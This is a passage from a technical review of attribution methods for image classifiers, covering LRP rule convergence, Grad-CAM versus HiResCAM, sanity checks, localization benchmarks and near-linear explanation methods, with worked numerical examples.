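Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, object that the theory doesn't determine the map either. If the root points stay fixed for small changes in a layer's input, the result is similar to gradient × input. If they vary with the input, a suitable choice of root points can justify any map. The calculation is also valid only if the root point is in the same linear region as the input. In a small trained network, Sixt and Landgraf found that many root points were outside that region.

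### When different units get the same map

With the z⁺ rule, moving relevance down one layer means multiplying it by a matrix without negative entries. Suppose two deep units, A and B, both receive input from two units below. A passes two thirds of its relevance to the first and one third to the second, and B does the opposite. Multiplying by 3 to avoid fractions gives the matrix

[[2, 1], [1, 2]].

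If every layer has this matrix, the rows of its powers show where the relevance of A and B ends up:

| Layers | Starting from A | Starting from B | Cosine between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 5, 4 | 4, 5 | 0.976 |
| 3 | 14, 13 | 13, 14 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 122, 121 | 121, 122 | 0.99997 |

After five layers, the two maps are practically the same. The matrix is approaching rank one, where all its rows are multiples of a single row. Any starting relevance then produces the same map except for its overall brightness, which software usually rescales before displaying the map.

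*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) proves that products of non-negative matrices converge to rank one in general, provided the matrices settle towards a limit and some special cases don't arise. Each row of the product is a non-negative combination of the rows of the next matrix, so the rows can only move closer together. Negative entries can prevent this, but don't always. The rows of [[2, −1], [1, 2]] are at right angles and remain so in every power. In powers of [[2, −1], [−1, 2]], the rows approach opposite directions, so the powers still converge to rank one.

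In a convolutional network, relevance spreads only within a unit's receptive field, so the maps of two units at distant positions can still differ. Two channels at the same position share a receptive field, so a map may correctly show which part of the image the deep unit responded to but be the same for a snow detector and a fur detector.

Sixt and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network for CIFAR-10, with 200 images for each. They propagated two random sets of relevance scores back from the last layer and measured the cosine between the results in each earlier layer. The cosine reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the methods with modified rules. With the z⁺ rule, the median exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. They also compared the maps for an image's true class and a random class, using a similarity index whose maximum is 1. The index was very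 close to 1 for the methods that converged and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) had already reported that LRP maps for different classes were almost identical in AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet.

| Method | Does the map stop depending on the unit? |
|---|---|
| Gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad | No |
| LRP-0 | No |
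| DeepLIFT, which passes down differences from a reference image | No |
| Occlusion | No |
| LRP-α1β0, deep Taylor decomposition | Yes |
| LRP-α2β1 | Yes |
| LRP-α5β4 | Partly in VGG-16, considerably in ResNet-50 |
| Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet | Yes, but for a different reason |

DeepLIFT avoids convergence because its positive and negative scores influence each other as it propagates them back to the pixels. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

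Using LRP-0 in the final, fully connected layers and an αβ rule in the convolutional layers only partly helps. In VGG-16, the final layers can then make one area of the map brighter than another, but they can't change which details stand out within an area. In ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the maps still converge. Subtracting the map for all other classes from the map for one class shows how the classes differ, but doesn't stop the maps from converging.

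Depth therefore creates a trade-off for LRP. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that LRP-α2β1 worked well on an eight-layer network but that LRP-α1β0 was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. The rule that keeps maps clean in deeper networks is also the one that loses information about the starting unit fastest. Raising α and β far enough stops the convergence, but the maps become noisy.

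Rules closer to LRP-0 may be a better compromise. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compared four rules on artificial data where the correct answer was known. On the easier tasks, LRP-ε and LRP-γ placed about 93–98% of the relevance correctly and consistently outperformed the αβ and z⁺ rules. When the signal was sparse, every rule placed less than a quarter of the relevance correctly. These tests used graph networks, so the ranking may not hold for images. In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024), LRP-ε performed about as well on its own as in combination with LRP-α1β0.

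### Guided backpropagation redraws the image

Guided backpropagation calculates the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back to the pixels. DeconvNet does the same but ignores whether the ReLU was active for the input image. Nie and colleagues explain why both methods produce crisp pictures that resemble the input image.

In a network with random filters, an image patch activates the filters that happen to point partly in its direction. The average of many such filters looks like the patch. An ordinary gradient sums these filters with random positive and negative weights, which produces noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, so the sum approaches the average and the map reproduces the image, whichever output is being explained. Nie and colleagues prove this for a random network with one convolutional layer and sufficiently many filters.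 DeconvNet has a similar effect only with max pooling.

Trained filters ignore some patches, such as those without edges, so the maps of a trained network reproduce only part of the image. They still barely depend on the class. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the other two maps stayed almost the same. Replacing the weights of the fully connected layers with random ones also hardly changed the guided backpropagation map. Such a map is mostly a filtered copy of the input, so it gives little information about why a deep unit responded.

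### Randomization checks and the reply from LRP's developers

Adebayo and colleagues introduced a common "sanity check" for attribution methods in 2018. It replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output, and measures how much the attribution map changes. If the map stays the same, it can't be explaining what the randomized layers had learned. Sixt and colleagues found that the methods that converged also failed this check, because their maps hardly changed even after some convolutional layers were randomized.

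*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) is a reply by several of LRP's developers. They first show that a map of pure noise passes the check almost perfectly, because two noise maps have nothing in common. This gives noisy gradient maps an unfair advantage. The result can also depend on details of the measurement. According to an earlier study they cite, integrated gradients fail the check if one ignores the signs of the scores but pass if one keeps them.

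They also argue that a correct map shouldn't change completely. If the earlier layers don't respond to a pixel, no later layer can depend on it, whether its weights are trained or random. In VGG-16, uniform areas such as a lake's surface remained irrelevant after they randomized the upper layers. Residual networks change even less, because the shortcut carries the old signal past the randomized weights. In a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomizing a layer were still clearly correlated.

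Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did much better than gradients in an occlusion test. Binder and colleagues replaced parts of the image with a blurred copy and compared the drop in the class probability with the scores that each method's map gave those parts.

This is a good argument against ranking methods by the randomization check, but it doesn't refute the proof about non-negative matrices. The cosine test and the comparison between classes don't randomize any weights. The VGG-16 demonstration also uses a different LRP variant from the one that converges fastest. It applies LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and LRP-γ in the convolutional layers, with γ falling from 1 to 0.01.

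The occlusion results are compatible with those of Sixt and colleagues. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a map that always highlights the foreground will usually highlight what the classifier needs. It will do well in an occlusion test even if it would be the same for any other class. Deep units are a harder case, since several of them may respond to different features of the same object. A simple precaution is to compute the maps of a few other channels at the same position. If all the maps look the same, the original one gives little information about its channel, but differences between them may still be noise.

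Sixt and Landgraf mention a later claim by Arras and colleagues that deep Taylor maps do not have this problem. They tried to reproduce the result and saw the attempt as a further sign that a map's quality is hard to judge by experiment.

### Faults that remain in a linear network

Some attribution errors have nothing to do with nonlinearity. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two networks that compute the same function should get the same attributions, and show that LRP and DeepLIFT can violate this. Suppose one unit simply returns the first of two pixels, x₁. Another computes

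ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂),

which also equals x₁ as long as neither pixel is negative. With both pixels at 1, the z⁺ rule gives the first unit's response entirely to x₁. For the second unit, it passes all the relevance to the first ReLU, which splits it equally between the pixels. The second pixel gets a score of ½ without having any effect on the response, even though the unit is exactly linear on these inputs. LRP-0 gives the right answer, 1 and 0, in both cases.

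LRP-0 has a different problem, which shows up in the earlier example of a unit that uses weights of +1 and −1 to cancel the stray light reaching both pixels. If the object contributes 2 and the stray light 5, the pixels are 7 and 5, and the methods give:

| Method | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation, DeconvNet | 1 | −1 |
| LRP-0, or integrated gradients from a black image | 7 | −5 |
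| PatternAttribution | 2 | 0 |

The scores in the second row add up to 2, as they should, but the first two rows both mark the second pixel, which receives only stray light. Kindermans and colleagues, in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, developed PatternNet and PatternAttribution to find the part of the input that does vary with the response. For a linear unit with response y, they estimate the direction of this variation from data as

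a = cov(x, y) / var(y).

Here the stray light is unrelated to the object's brightness, so a = (1, 0). PatternNet uses this direction in place of the weights. PatternAttribution multiplies the weights by this direction element by element, which gives (1 · 1, −1 · 0) = (1, 0), and scales the result by the response of 2. For units with a ReLU, both methods estimate separate directions for inputs that turn the unit on and inputs that don't.

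The z⁺ rule also returns 2 and 0 in this example, but only because the second weight is negative. If the second pixel instead measured how much light a shadow had removed from the first, its weight would be +1, and the rule would assign it credit too.

The same problem appears in trained networks. For every neuron in VGG-16, Kindermans and colleagues estimated which part of the input carried the signal, removed it, and measured how well a linear readout could still predict the response from the rest. Using the neuron's weights as the signal's direction worked somewhat in the first layer, but in higher layers it was not much better than using a random direction. Directions learned from data did much better. This offers another explanation for noisy maps of deep units. At each layer, the weights cancel distracting parts of the input during the forward pass, but LRP-0 includes them again during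 the backward pass.

Accounting for nonlinearity still helps. Kindermans and colleagues also replaced patches of photographs with their average colour, starting with the patches that scored highest on each method's map. The class probability fell fastest with the version of PatternAttribution that accounts for ReLUs. The version that treats every unit as linear did worse than gradient × input.

A method that gets linear units right can also produce converging maps for deep units. Sixt and colleagues found that PatternNet and PatternAttribution converge towards a single map in VGG-16, although PatternAttribution does so more slowly than the z⁺ rule. Integrated gradients produce different maps for different units and can also handle the stray light, but only from the right baseline. Starting from (5, 5), the same scene without the object, they give 2 and 0. To choose that baseline, a user must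 already know which part of the image is stray light.

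## Choosing the layer at which to explain a decision

An explanation of a class score can stop at a deep layer and divide the score among the positions in that layer, instead of going back to the pixels. The result then depends on g, the map from that layer to the class scores, and can be exact where g is a weighted sum.

### An exact account of the last step

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for networks that average each channel over the image and then compute one weighted sum per class. Let Aₖ(p) be the activation of channel k in cell p of the last convolutional layer, Z the number of cells, and wₖ the channel's weight for the class. Leaving out the constant, the score is

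s = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σₚ Aₖ(p) = Σₚ (1/Z) Σₖ wₖAₖ(p).

Swapping the two sums splits the score into one contribution per cell. Take a layer with four cells and two channels, whose weights for the class are 4 and −2:

| Cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Contribution to the score | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Top right | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
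| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The channels average 1 and 0.75, so the score is 4 · 1 − 2 · 0.75 = 2.5, which is also the sum of the four contributions.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the idea to networks that end differently. They replace the weights with the average gradient of the score over all cells:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σₚ ∂s/∂Aₖ(p), map(p) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ(p)).

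In a network that ends in global averaging and one linear layer, every gradient equals wₖ/Z. Before its final ReLU, Grad-CAM therefore gives exactly the contributions in the table. The ReLU sets the −1 in the bottom left cell to zero, so the map adds up to 3.5 instead of 2.5, and a viewer can't see that this part of the image counted against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because maps without it sometimes highlighted more than the desired class.

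In other networks, averaging the gradients can give wrong answers even if g is linear. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) considers networks whose final linear layer has a separate weight for every cell. Suppose a channel has an activation of 2 in each of two cells, with weights of 3 and −1, so the cells contribute 6 and −2. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 1 and assigns 2 to both cells. HiResCAM instead multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which is gradient × input applied to a deep layer. It is exact at the last convolutional layer if only one linear layer follows. For other networks and layers, Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient method with such a guarantee.

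Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested how much this matters in a trained network. They modified a VGG-16 so that its first fully connected layer ignored the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in the last convolutional layer, which prevented the bottom 24% of the image from affecting the class scores. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% without the modification. They then made images with two animals of the same class, one in this bottom strip and one above it. The norm of the Grad-CAM map within the strip was about 22% of its norm over the whole image, while the HiResCAM map was zero there.

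### From a cell to the pixels beneath it

HiResCAM's maps had a different error in this experiment. They were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% had no effect on the score. The pixels in between could affect the score through cells higher in the feature map, whose receptive fields extend down into that area.

This happens because all these methods end by enlarging the map to the size of the image, as if each cell stood for the pixels directly beneath it. In a ResNet-50 the last map usually has 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide, but its receptive field is wider than the whole image. The weighted sum in g correctly gives the cell's contribution to the score, but the cell's activation is itself a nonlinear function of all the pixels in that field.

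A deep layer's map can highlight the wrong part of the image even when the network is linear. A filter with weights 1, 0, 0 copies every pixel one column to the right. After ten such layers, a bright pixel in column 20 activates column 30, and the enlarged map highlights column 30 of the image, which may be dark. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that in the worst case a CAM map gives no credit to the pixel responsible for the prediction.

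Trained networks are usually less extreme, since pixels near the centre of a receptive field have the most influence. But a Grad-CAM map of a husky classifier could still mislead an auditor. A cell over the dog's back might be active because of the surrounding snow, and the map would then highlight the dog. Grad-CAM doesn't always hide such a bias, though. In a study by Colin and colleagues, its maps helped participants predict the outputs of a classifier that relied on the background.

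Enlarging also blurs the map. *AttributionLab* (2023) names this as a common reason why Grad-CAM marks many pixels that don't matter.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM is known for clean maps and gradient methods for noisy ones, which may partly be because people usually apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer and gradient methods to the image. Grad-CAM then has much less of the network to explain. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) therefore compares methods at the same layers of a VGG11 and a ResNet18. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extends the comparison to seven networks, including VGG19 and ResNet152.

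Each test image was a 2×2 grid of four ImageNet photographs from different classes, all of which the network classified with at least 99% confidence. Each method then explained the network's score for one of the four classes. The localization score is the share of all positive attribution that falls on the photograph of that class. A perfect map scores 1, and a uniform map scores 0.25. At a middle or final layer, the method took that layer's activations as its input, and the resulting map was enlarged.

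A stricter version of the test passed each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own classifier. Only one photograph could then affect the score being explained, so any attribution to the other three was certainly wrong. The test also included a second photograph of the same class in the opposite corner, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class.

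| Method | Grid, applied to the image | Grid, applied to the last layer | Separated photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Little better than a uniform map | High | Nearly perfect at every layer |
| Grad-CAM | Typically worse than a uniform map | High | Also highlights the second photograph of the class |
| LRP with the z⁺ rule | High | High | Nearly perfect at every layer |
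| Occlusion | Lower than at deeper layers | High | High, with a slight drop at deeper layers |

At the last layer, gradient × input and integrated gradients localized about as well as Grad-CAM. For the ResNets, this follows from the arithmetic above, since all three methods give the same positive contributions when g is a weighted sum of averaged channels and integrated gradients uses a baseline of zero. The result is more informative for VGG19, where g still contains max pooling and several fully connected layers.

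However, the differences on the separated photographs are real. The gradient is zero for photographs that can't affect the score, but Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole grid and applies that average everywhere. Taimeskhanov and colleagues later found the same flaw with their blind strip.

Part of Grad-CAM's advantage over pixel maps comes simply from being coarse. Rao and colleagues blurred the pixel maps and compared their localization scores with those of Grad-CAM at the last layer. The table shows the rank correlation across images, with the best blur for each case:

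| Network | Integrated gradients | Blurred | Gradient × input | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

On VGG networks, blurred integrated gradients localized at least as well as Grad-CAM, even though integrated gradients cover every layer. The best reported results came from blur windows 65 or 129 pixels wide on photographs 224 pixels wide. Blurring works because positive and negative attributions to neighbouring pixels partly cancel, leaving the net contribution of the area. In ResNets, blurring gradient × input barely helped. Rao and colleagues attribute this to batch normalization, which centres the inputs and so makes the sign of a contribution almost random. Blurring also barely helped in a VGG with batch normalization.

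### What a localization score can show

A correct map can score low on the ordinary grid. When a grid contains two breeds of dog, the features of one can raise the classifier's score for the other, and a correct map should then highlight both. Draelos and Carin make a similar argument against judging maps by their overlap with objects. If a classifier recognizes trains by the tracks, a correct map highlights the tracks and overlaps poorly with the train.

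A less accurate map can overlap more with the objects in an image. For a ResNet-34 variant that ends in one linear layer, HiResCAM gives the exact contributions of the cells, but Grad-CAM's maps overlapped slightly more with the objects (31.8% compared with 29.1%). In a comparison of 250 pairs of maps, people found Grad-CAM's highlights bigger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes.

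A high score doesn't prove much either. A map that colours one photograph evenly and leaves the other three blank scores a perfect 1 without identifying any important feature. The version with separated photographs can prove a method wrong, but, as Rao and colleagues note, passing it is necessary but not sufficient, because nobody knows the correct attributions within a photograph.

LRP's results show that a method can score well without accounting for most of the network. Its scores at the image were poor when γ, the extra weight for positive contributions, was 0.01 or below, and good at higher values, including under the z⁺ rule. Rao and colleagues explain that a rule that suppresses negative contributions preserves the signs from the last layer down to the image. The pixel map is then well localized because the last layer's map was, even though the pixel map ignores negative contributions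 in the layers between. This fits the finding by Sixt and colleagues that such rules lose information about the starting unit.

The z⁺ rule can also fail the stricter test, because it can credit inputs whose effects on the score cancel. When Rao and colleagues add two units whose effects cancel, the rule assigns nearly all the relevance to photographs that have no effect on the score.

### A simpler g leaves more unexplained

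Choosing a deeper layer makes g simpler but leaves more of the network in h, which the explanation doesn't cover. At the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, g contains no ReLUs, and the map shows only which cells supported the class, not whether they responded to fur, snow or a watermark.

Middle layers aren't necessarily a good compromise. Across the seven networks, the localization of integrated gradients and gradient × input improved steadily with depth, but Grad-CAM localized poorly except near the last layer. Selvaraju and colleagues had already found that Grad-CAM maps distinguish classes less well at shallower layers of a ResNet. They describe αₖ as a partial linearization of the network after the chosen layer, and an earlier layer leaves more nonlinear steps to linearize. Using one weight for a whole channel also becomes less plausible at earlier layers, because the same edge detector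 may support "husky" at the tip of an ear and count against it along a fence.

Another option is to change the network instead, so that its last layer is finer. Zhou and colleagues removed several late layers from GoogLeNet and added a new one, which increased the last map from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14 cells. They drew boxes around the highlighted areas for the five most likely classes. The share of images in which no box correctly located the object fell from 49.3% to 43.0%. But the classification error rose from 31.9% to 35.0%, and the map explains the modified network, not the original one.

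The right layer therefore depends on the question. The last layer is enough to show roughly where the evidence for a class lies, provided g is linear there. A user who wants to know which pixels made those cells active needs an earlier layer or a direct test, such as covering the snow and running the network again.

### Combining several layers

In a ReLU network without bias terms, gradient × activation adds up to the class score at every layer, so the layers differ only in how they divide that score. *Towards Better Visual Explanations for Deep Image Classifiers*, by Grabska-Barwińska, Rannen-Triki and colleagues, shows how close a real network comes to this. For a photograph of a gazelle, a VGG-16 gave the correct class a score of 23.7. The attributions added up to 15.7 at the image, between 15.8 and 16.0 at the first twelve convolutional layers, and 20.0 at the last one. In each case,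 the rest of the score comes from the bias terms in later layers.

An earlier method, FullGrad, adds maps of these constants' contributions to the pixel map, and the result looks much better than the pixel map alone. Since most of the constants in VGG-16 contribute almost nothing, Grabska-Barwińska and colleagues suspected that the improvement came from combining layers. Their method, DeepMaps, takes the absolute values of the attributions for each layer's activations, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, enlarges the resulting maps and adds them up. In tests that remove pixels, it did better than FullGrad and Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and was competitive on ResNet-50. However, after taking absolute values and rescaling, the combined map no longer adds up to the class score, so we can't read it as shares of the decision.

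Layer-CAM gives every cell its own weight and, according to *Combi-CAM* (2026), takes the maximum over the maps from several stages. This adds finer detail from shallow layers, but the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that the noise in those layers' gradients also accumulates.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio et al., 2026) proposes RefineCAM, which multiplies the maps instead, so the deep map suppresses noise in the shallow one. A pixel stands out only if both maps highlight it. The weakness is that the shallow map can't restore anything the deep one leaves out. In the blind-strip experiment, for instance, multiplying by the HiResCAM map would still leave 61% of the image blank.

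RefineCAM outperformed existing methods on ARCC, a measure from the same paper that scores maps on compactness, stability, and how well they rank pixels by their effect on the prediction. Finer maps have an advantage on compactness, but ARCC has some independent support. Domeniconi and colleagues placed small geometric shapes on busy backgrounds unrelated to the class, so the correct map should mark only the shape. Of the measures they compared, ARCC agreed best with these correct maps. The popular Average Drop, which keeps only the highlighted parts of the image and measures how far the class probability falls, agreed worst. It even gave a good score to a map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels.

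The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes methods that sharpen CAM maps with another pretrained model, such as DINO. The sharper outline then partly reflects what the other model has learned rather than what the classifier used.

Finer resolution doesn't always solve the problem. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) applied Grad-CAM to brain-scan networks in tasks where the relevant region was known. Grad-CAM failed to locate the region reliably at any of four depths, whereas SmoothGrad, which works at the level of the image, succeeded consistently.

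Even an exact map may not explain why the network preferred one class to another. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) compares the maps for a network's two most likely classes and measures the overlap between their top 5% of pixels. For most CAM methods, it could not show that the typical overlap was below half. The test is strict for coarse maps, since 5% of a 7 by 7 map is only about two and a half cells, and the evidence for two dog breeds may well lie in the same cells. The paper's own method removes from the target class's gradient whatever it shares with the gradients of classes that the network often confuses with the target. Where g is linear, a simpler option is to map the difference between the two class scores. This difference is a weighted sum of the channels, where each weight is the difference between the two classes' weights for that channel, so each cell's contribution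 to it is also exact.

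## Making deep units closer to linear

When g is a weighted sum, a map can divide a class score exactly, but it doesn't explain the deep activations behind the score. Researchers have proposed several ways to extend linear explanations through h to the pixels. Some compute the affine function that a network applies to one image, or a smoothed version of that function, and others change the network. How linear a unit is correlates modestly with how well people predict it, which gives some reason to try these approaches.

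### The affine function at one image

If we freeze every ReLU and every max-pooling choice in its state for one image, the network becomes y = Fx + r, where the matrix F holds the pixel weights and the residual r collects the effects of all the constants. Take the earlier XOR network,

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

At (0.6, 0.2) only the first ReLU is on, so the weights are 1 and 1, r is 0 and the output is 0.8. At (0.9, 0.8) both are on, so the weights are −1 and −1, r is 2 and the output is 2 − 1.7 = 0.3. The weights and r give the exact output at both points, but the weights have opposite signs.

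In *A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters*, Navarrete Michelini, Liu and colleagues (2019) call the frozen network a linear interpreter. They extract it without writing out F, which would be enormous, by sending the image and a probe through the network together. The image sets the ReLUs, and the probe uses the same settings. A probe of zeros returns r. A probe with a single bright pixel returns r plus that pixel's column of F, which lists the outputs that the pixel affects. The gradient of one output gives a row of F, which contains the pixel weights for that output.

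In image classifiers, F contributed surprisingly little to the score. Over 100 ImageNet photographs, r supplied most of the score on average, from 78.5% in AlexNet to 95.0% in DenseNet-161. The rows of F also did not look like templates, though a network with a small r could produce a high score by making the row for the correct class resemble the image. In VGG-19, most of r came from the constants in the first two layers and in the three layers before the fully connected ones.

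Tracing all these contributions back to the pixels gave noisy maps, in which neighbouring pixels often had opposite signs. The maps became clearer when Navarrete Michelini and colleagues assigned each pixel to the class it supported most. Most of the pixels assigned to the top class then lay on the object, though the team judged this only by looking at examples.

The percentages for r call for some caution because they depend on which pixel value counts as zero. Adding a constant to every pixel and correcting for it in the first layer shifts part of the score between Fx and r without changing any output. The share also varies between photographs, and for the gazelle in the previous section, the constants supplied only about a third of VGG-16's score.

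Linear interpreters were more informative for super-resolution networks, which enlarge small images. In these networks r was small, so Fx made up most of the output. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues used singular value decomposition to break F into pairs of patterns. When the frozen network receives the first pattern of a pair, Fx is a multiple of the second. In EDSR, a large super-resolution network, the input patterns were fine ripples confined to a small area, similar to wavelets, and the output patterns were recognisable pieces of the picture, such as an eye or a nose. A conventional enlarging filter would use waves that cover the whole image.

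### How soon the account changes

An exact account helps a user predict the network's outputs on other images only if they fall in the same linear region. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, tested how often similar images do. They trained fully connected networks with only ten ReLUs to tell ankle boots from bags and coats from pullovers. Of the 600 test images from each task, only about half had exactly the same pixel weights as their nearest neighbour.

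A photograph classifier has far more ReLUs, so two photographs will almost never fall in the same linear region. The weights in their two regions may still be similar, since Gamba and colleagues found that wide networks compute similar functions in neighbouring regions. But a linear interpreter cannot show how far from a given photograph its weights remain useful.

### Softening the gates in the backward pass

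Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, replace the weights at a single image with something closer to their average over similar images. Their method, the soft pullback (also known as an excitation pullback), leaves the network's predictions alone. Only on the way back to the pixels does it replace each ReLU's on or off state with

Φ(z/τ),

where z is the ReLU's input, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ is 0.6. An ordinary gradient counts a ReLU fully if its input is 0.1 and ignores it if its input is −0.1. The soft pullback counts them at 57% and 43%. If the input to a ReLU varies normally among similar images, with standard deviation τ, these are the probabilities that it is on. Averaging each ReLU separately gives the average weights only if the ReLUs also switch independently, which is a strong assumption.

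The soft pullback handles max pooling in the same way. If two positions have activations of 2.0 and 1.9, the gradient passes everything to the first, while the soft pullback passes 58% to the first and 42% to the second. The soft pullback differs from the softplus method of Dombrowski and colleagues, which explains a smoothed copy of the network with slightly different outputs.

The team tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table compares it with the plain gradient:

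| Measure | Better when | ResNet-50, gradient | ResNet-50, soft pullback | VGG-11, gradient | VGG-11, soft pullback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity (error in predicting how the score changes when the image does) | Low | 83.3 | 6.0 | 100.1 | 16.3 |
| Focus (share of attribution on the right photograph in a mosaic) | High | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Faithfulness correlation (agreement with the effect of replacing patches) | High | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
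| Maximum sensitivity (change in the map after a tiny change in the image) | Low | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.21 |

Satkiewicz and colleagues also replaced gradients with soft pullbacks in three other methods, including SmoothGrad, and repeated all the tests on a vision transformer. Across five measures, the pullback version was better in 46 of 60 comparisons, worse in 7 and not clearly different in 7. Infidelity, which improved in every comparison, is the measure closest to this report's definition of reliability, because it tests whether a map predicts the response to changed images.

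PullbackAscent, one of these methods, changes the image in five steps along the soft pullback and uses the total change as the map. With ten steps towards the class "ostrich", photographs without ostriches acquired necks, beaks and eyes, while ordinary gradients mostly produced noise. Such a picture is good evidence of what would raise the ostrich score, but an added beak cannot explain the original photograph's score, because the original had no beak.

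PullbackAscent's maps also depend less on the class than maps from the same procedure with gradients. For ResNet-50, the average similarity between the maps for two classes was 0.21 with PullbackAscent and 0.002 with gradients. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that this is because the classes share visual features. That is plausible, but the similarity would also be higher if softening made maps less specific. The maps are still far less similar than those from the z⁺ rule, which are nearly identical across classes.

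Soft pullbacks omit the constants' direct contributions to the score. The team argues that constants matter mainly because they determine which ReLUs are on, and the softened gates already take this into account. That is reasonable for a user who wants to know what would raise a response, but less satisfactory for one who wants to know why the response is already high, because much of a class score can come from the constants. The team tested only class scores and leaves hidden units to future work.

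### Splitting a network into two simpler ones

The method in Zimmermann and Loho (2026), *Hidden Monotonicity*, rests on the identity

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b.

A unit with weights 3 and −4 and inputs of 1 and 1 has the response ReLU(3 − 4) = 0, which hides the positive contribution of 3. The split version keeps max(3, 4) = 4 in one stream and the size of the negative contribution, 4, in the other, and their difference is again 0. Repeating this in every layer turns a ReLU network into two monotonic, convex networks without negative weights, whose difference equals the original output.

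*Don't trust your eyes* proves that neither of these properties makes a unit predictable from its extremes. Convexity ensures that the affine approximation at one image never overestimates a stream's output at another. But the original response is the difference between two streams, and both may be underestimated, so convexity gives no bound on that response.

Without negative weights nothing cancels, so activations and gradients explode in deep networks. Zimmermann and Loho keep the activations small by shifting or rescaling both streams. On the way back, they subtract part of the gradient at each layer, in an amount set by a number α. At α = 0 the result is the true gradient of the split network, and at α = 0.5 it is a multiple of the original network's gradient. The table shows how often the highest point of a VGG16 map fell on the object, and how much the map changed when the image changed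 slightly:

| α | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest point on the object | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

The true split gradient is extremely stable but locates objects worse than a random map, which scores 0.46. The proof by Sixt and colleagues may explain this, because the gradient is a product of non-negative matrices. The good results therefore come from a compromise between the split network and the original one. Some of the best versions also use a pooling rule that gives up monotonicity and convexity.

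Zimmermann and Loho used the split to modify a CAM method, the gradient and LRP, and chose the best layers and settings on separate images. The next table compares the best split method on each test with the best existing one:

| Test | Better when | VGG16, split | VGG16, existing | ResNet18, split | ResNet18, existing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest point on the object | High | 0.938 | 0.887 | 0.972 | 0.971 |
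| Share of attribution on the object | High | 0.651 | 0.632 | 0.673 | 0.664 |
| Fall in score when removing the top 20% of pixels | High | 2.40 | 2.47 | 1.40 | 1.76 |
| Maximum sensitivity | Low | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

On VGG16 the split methods improved on the existing ones in most tests, but on ResNet18 they gained almost nothing and did worse on two. No single split method produced all the best values. Guided backpropagation was the strongest competitor in several of the VGG16 tests, even though its maps barely depend on the class, so these tests measure how well a map locates the object more than how well it explains a particular score. They also provide little evidence about intermediate units, since every map explained a class score.

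### Adversarial training and flatter boundaries

A different approach is to train the network to behave more linearly. Adversarial training uses training data that includes images altered slightly to fool the network. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how this affects the boundaries between classes in CIFAR-10 networks.

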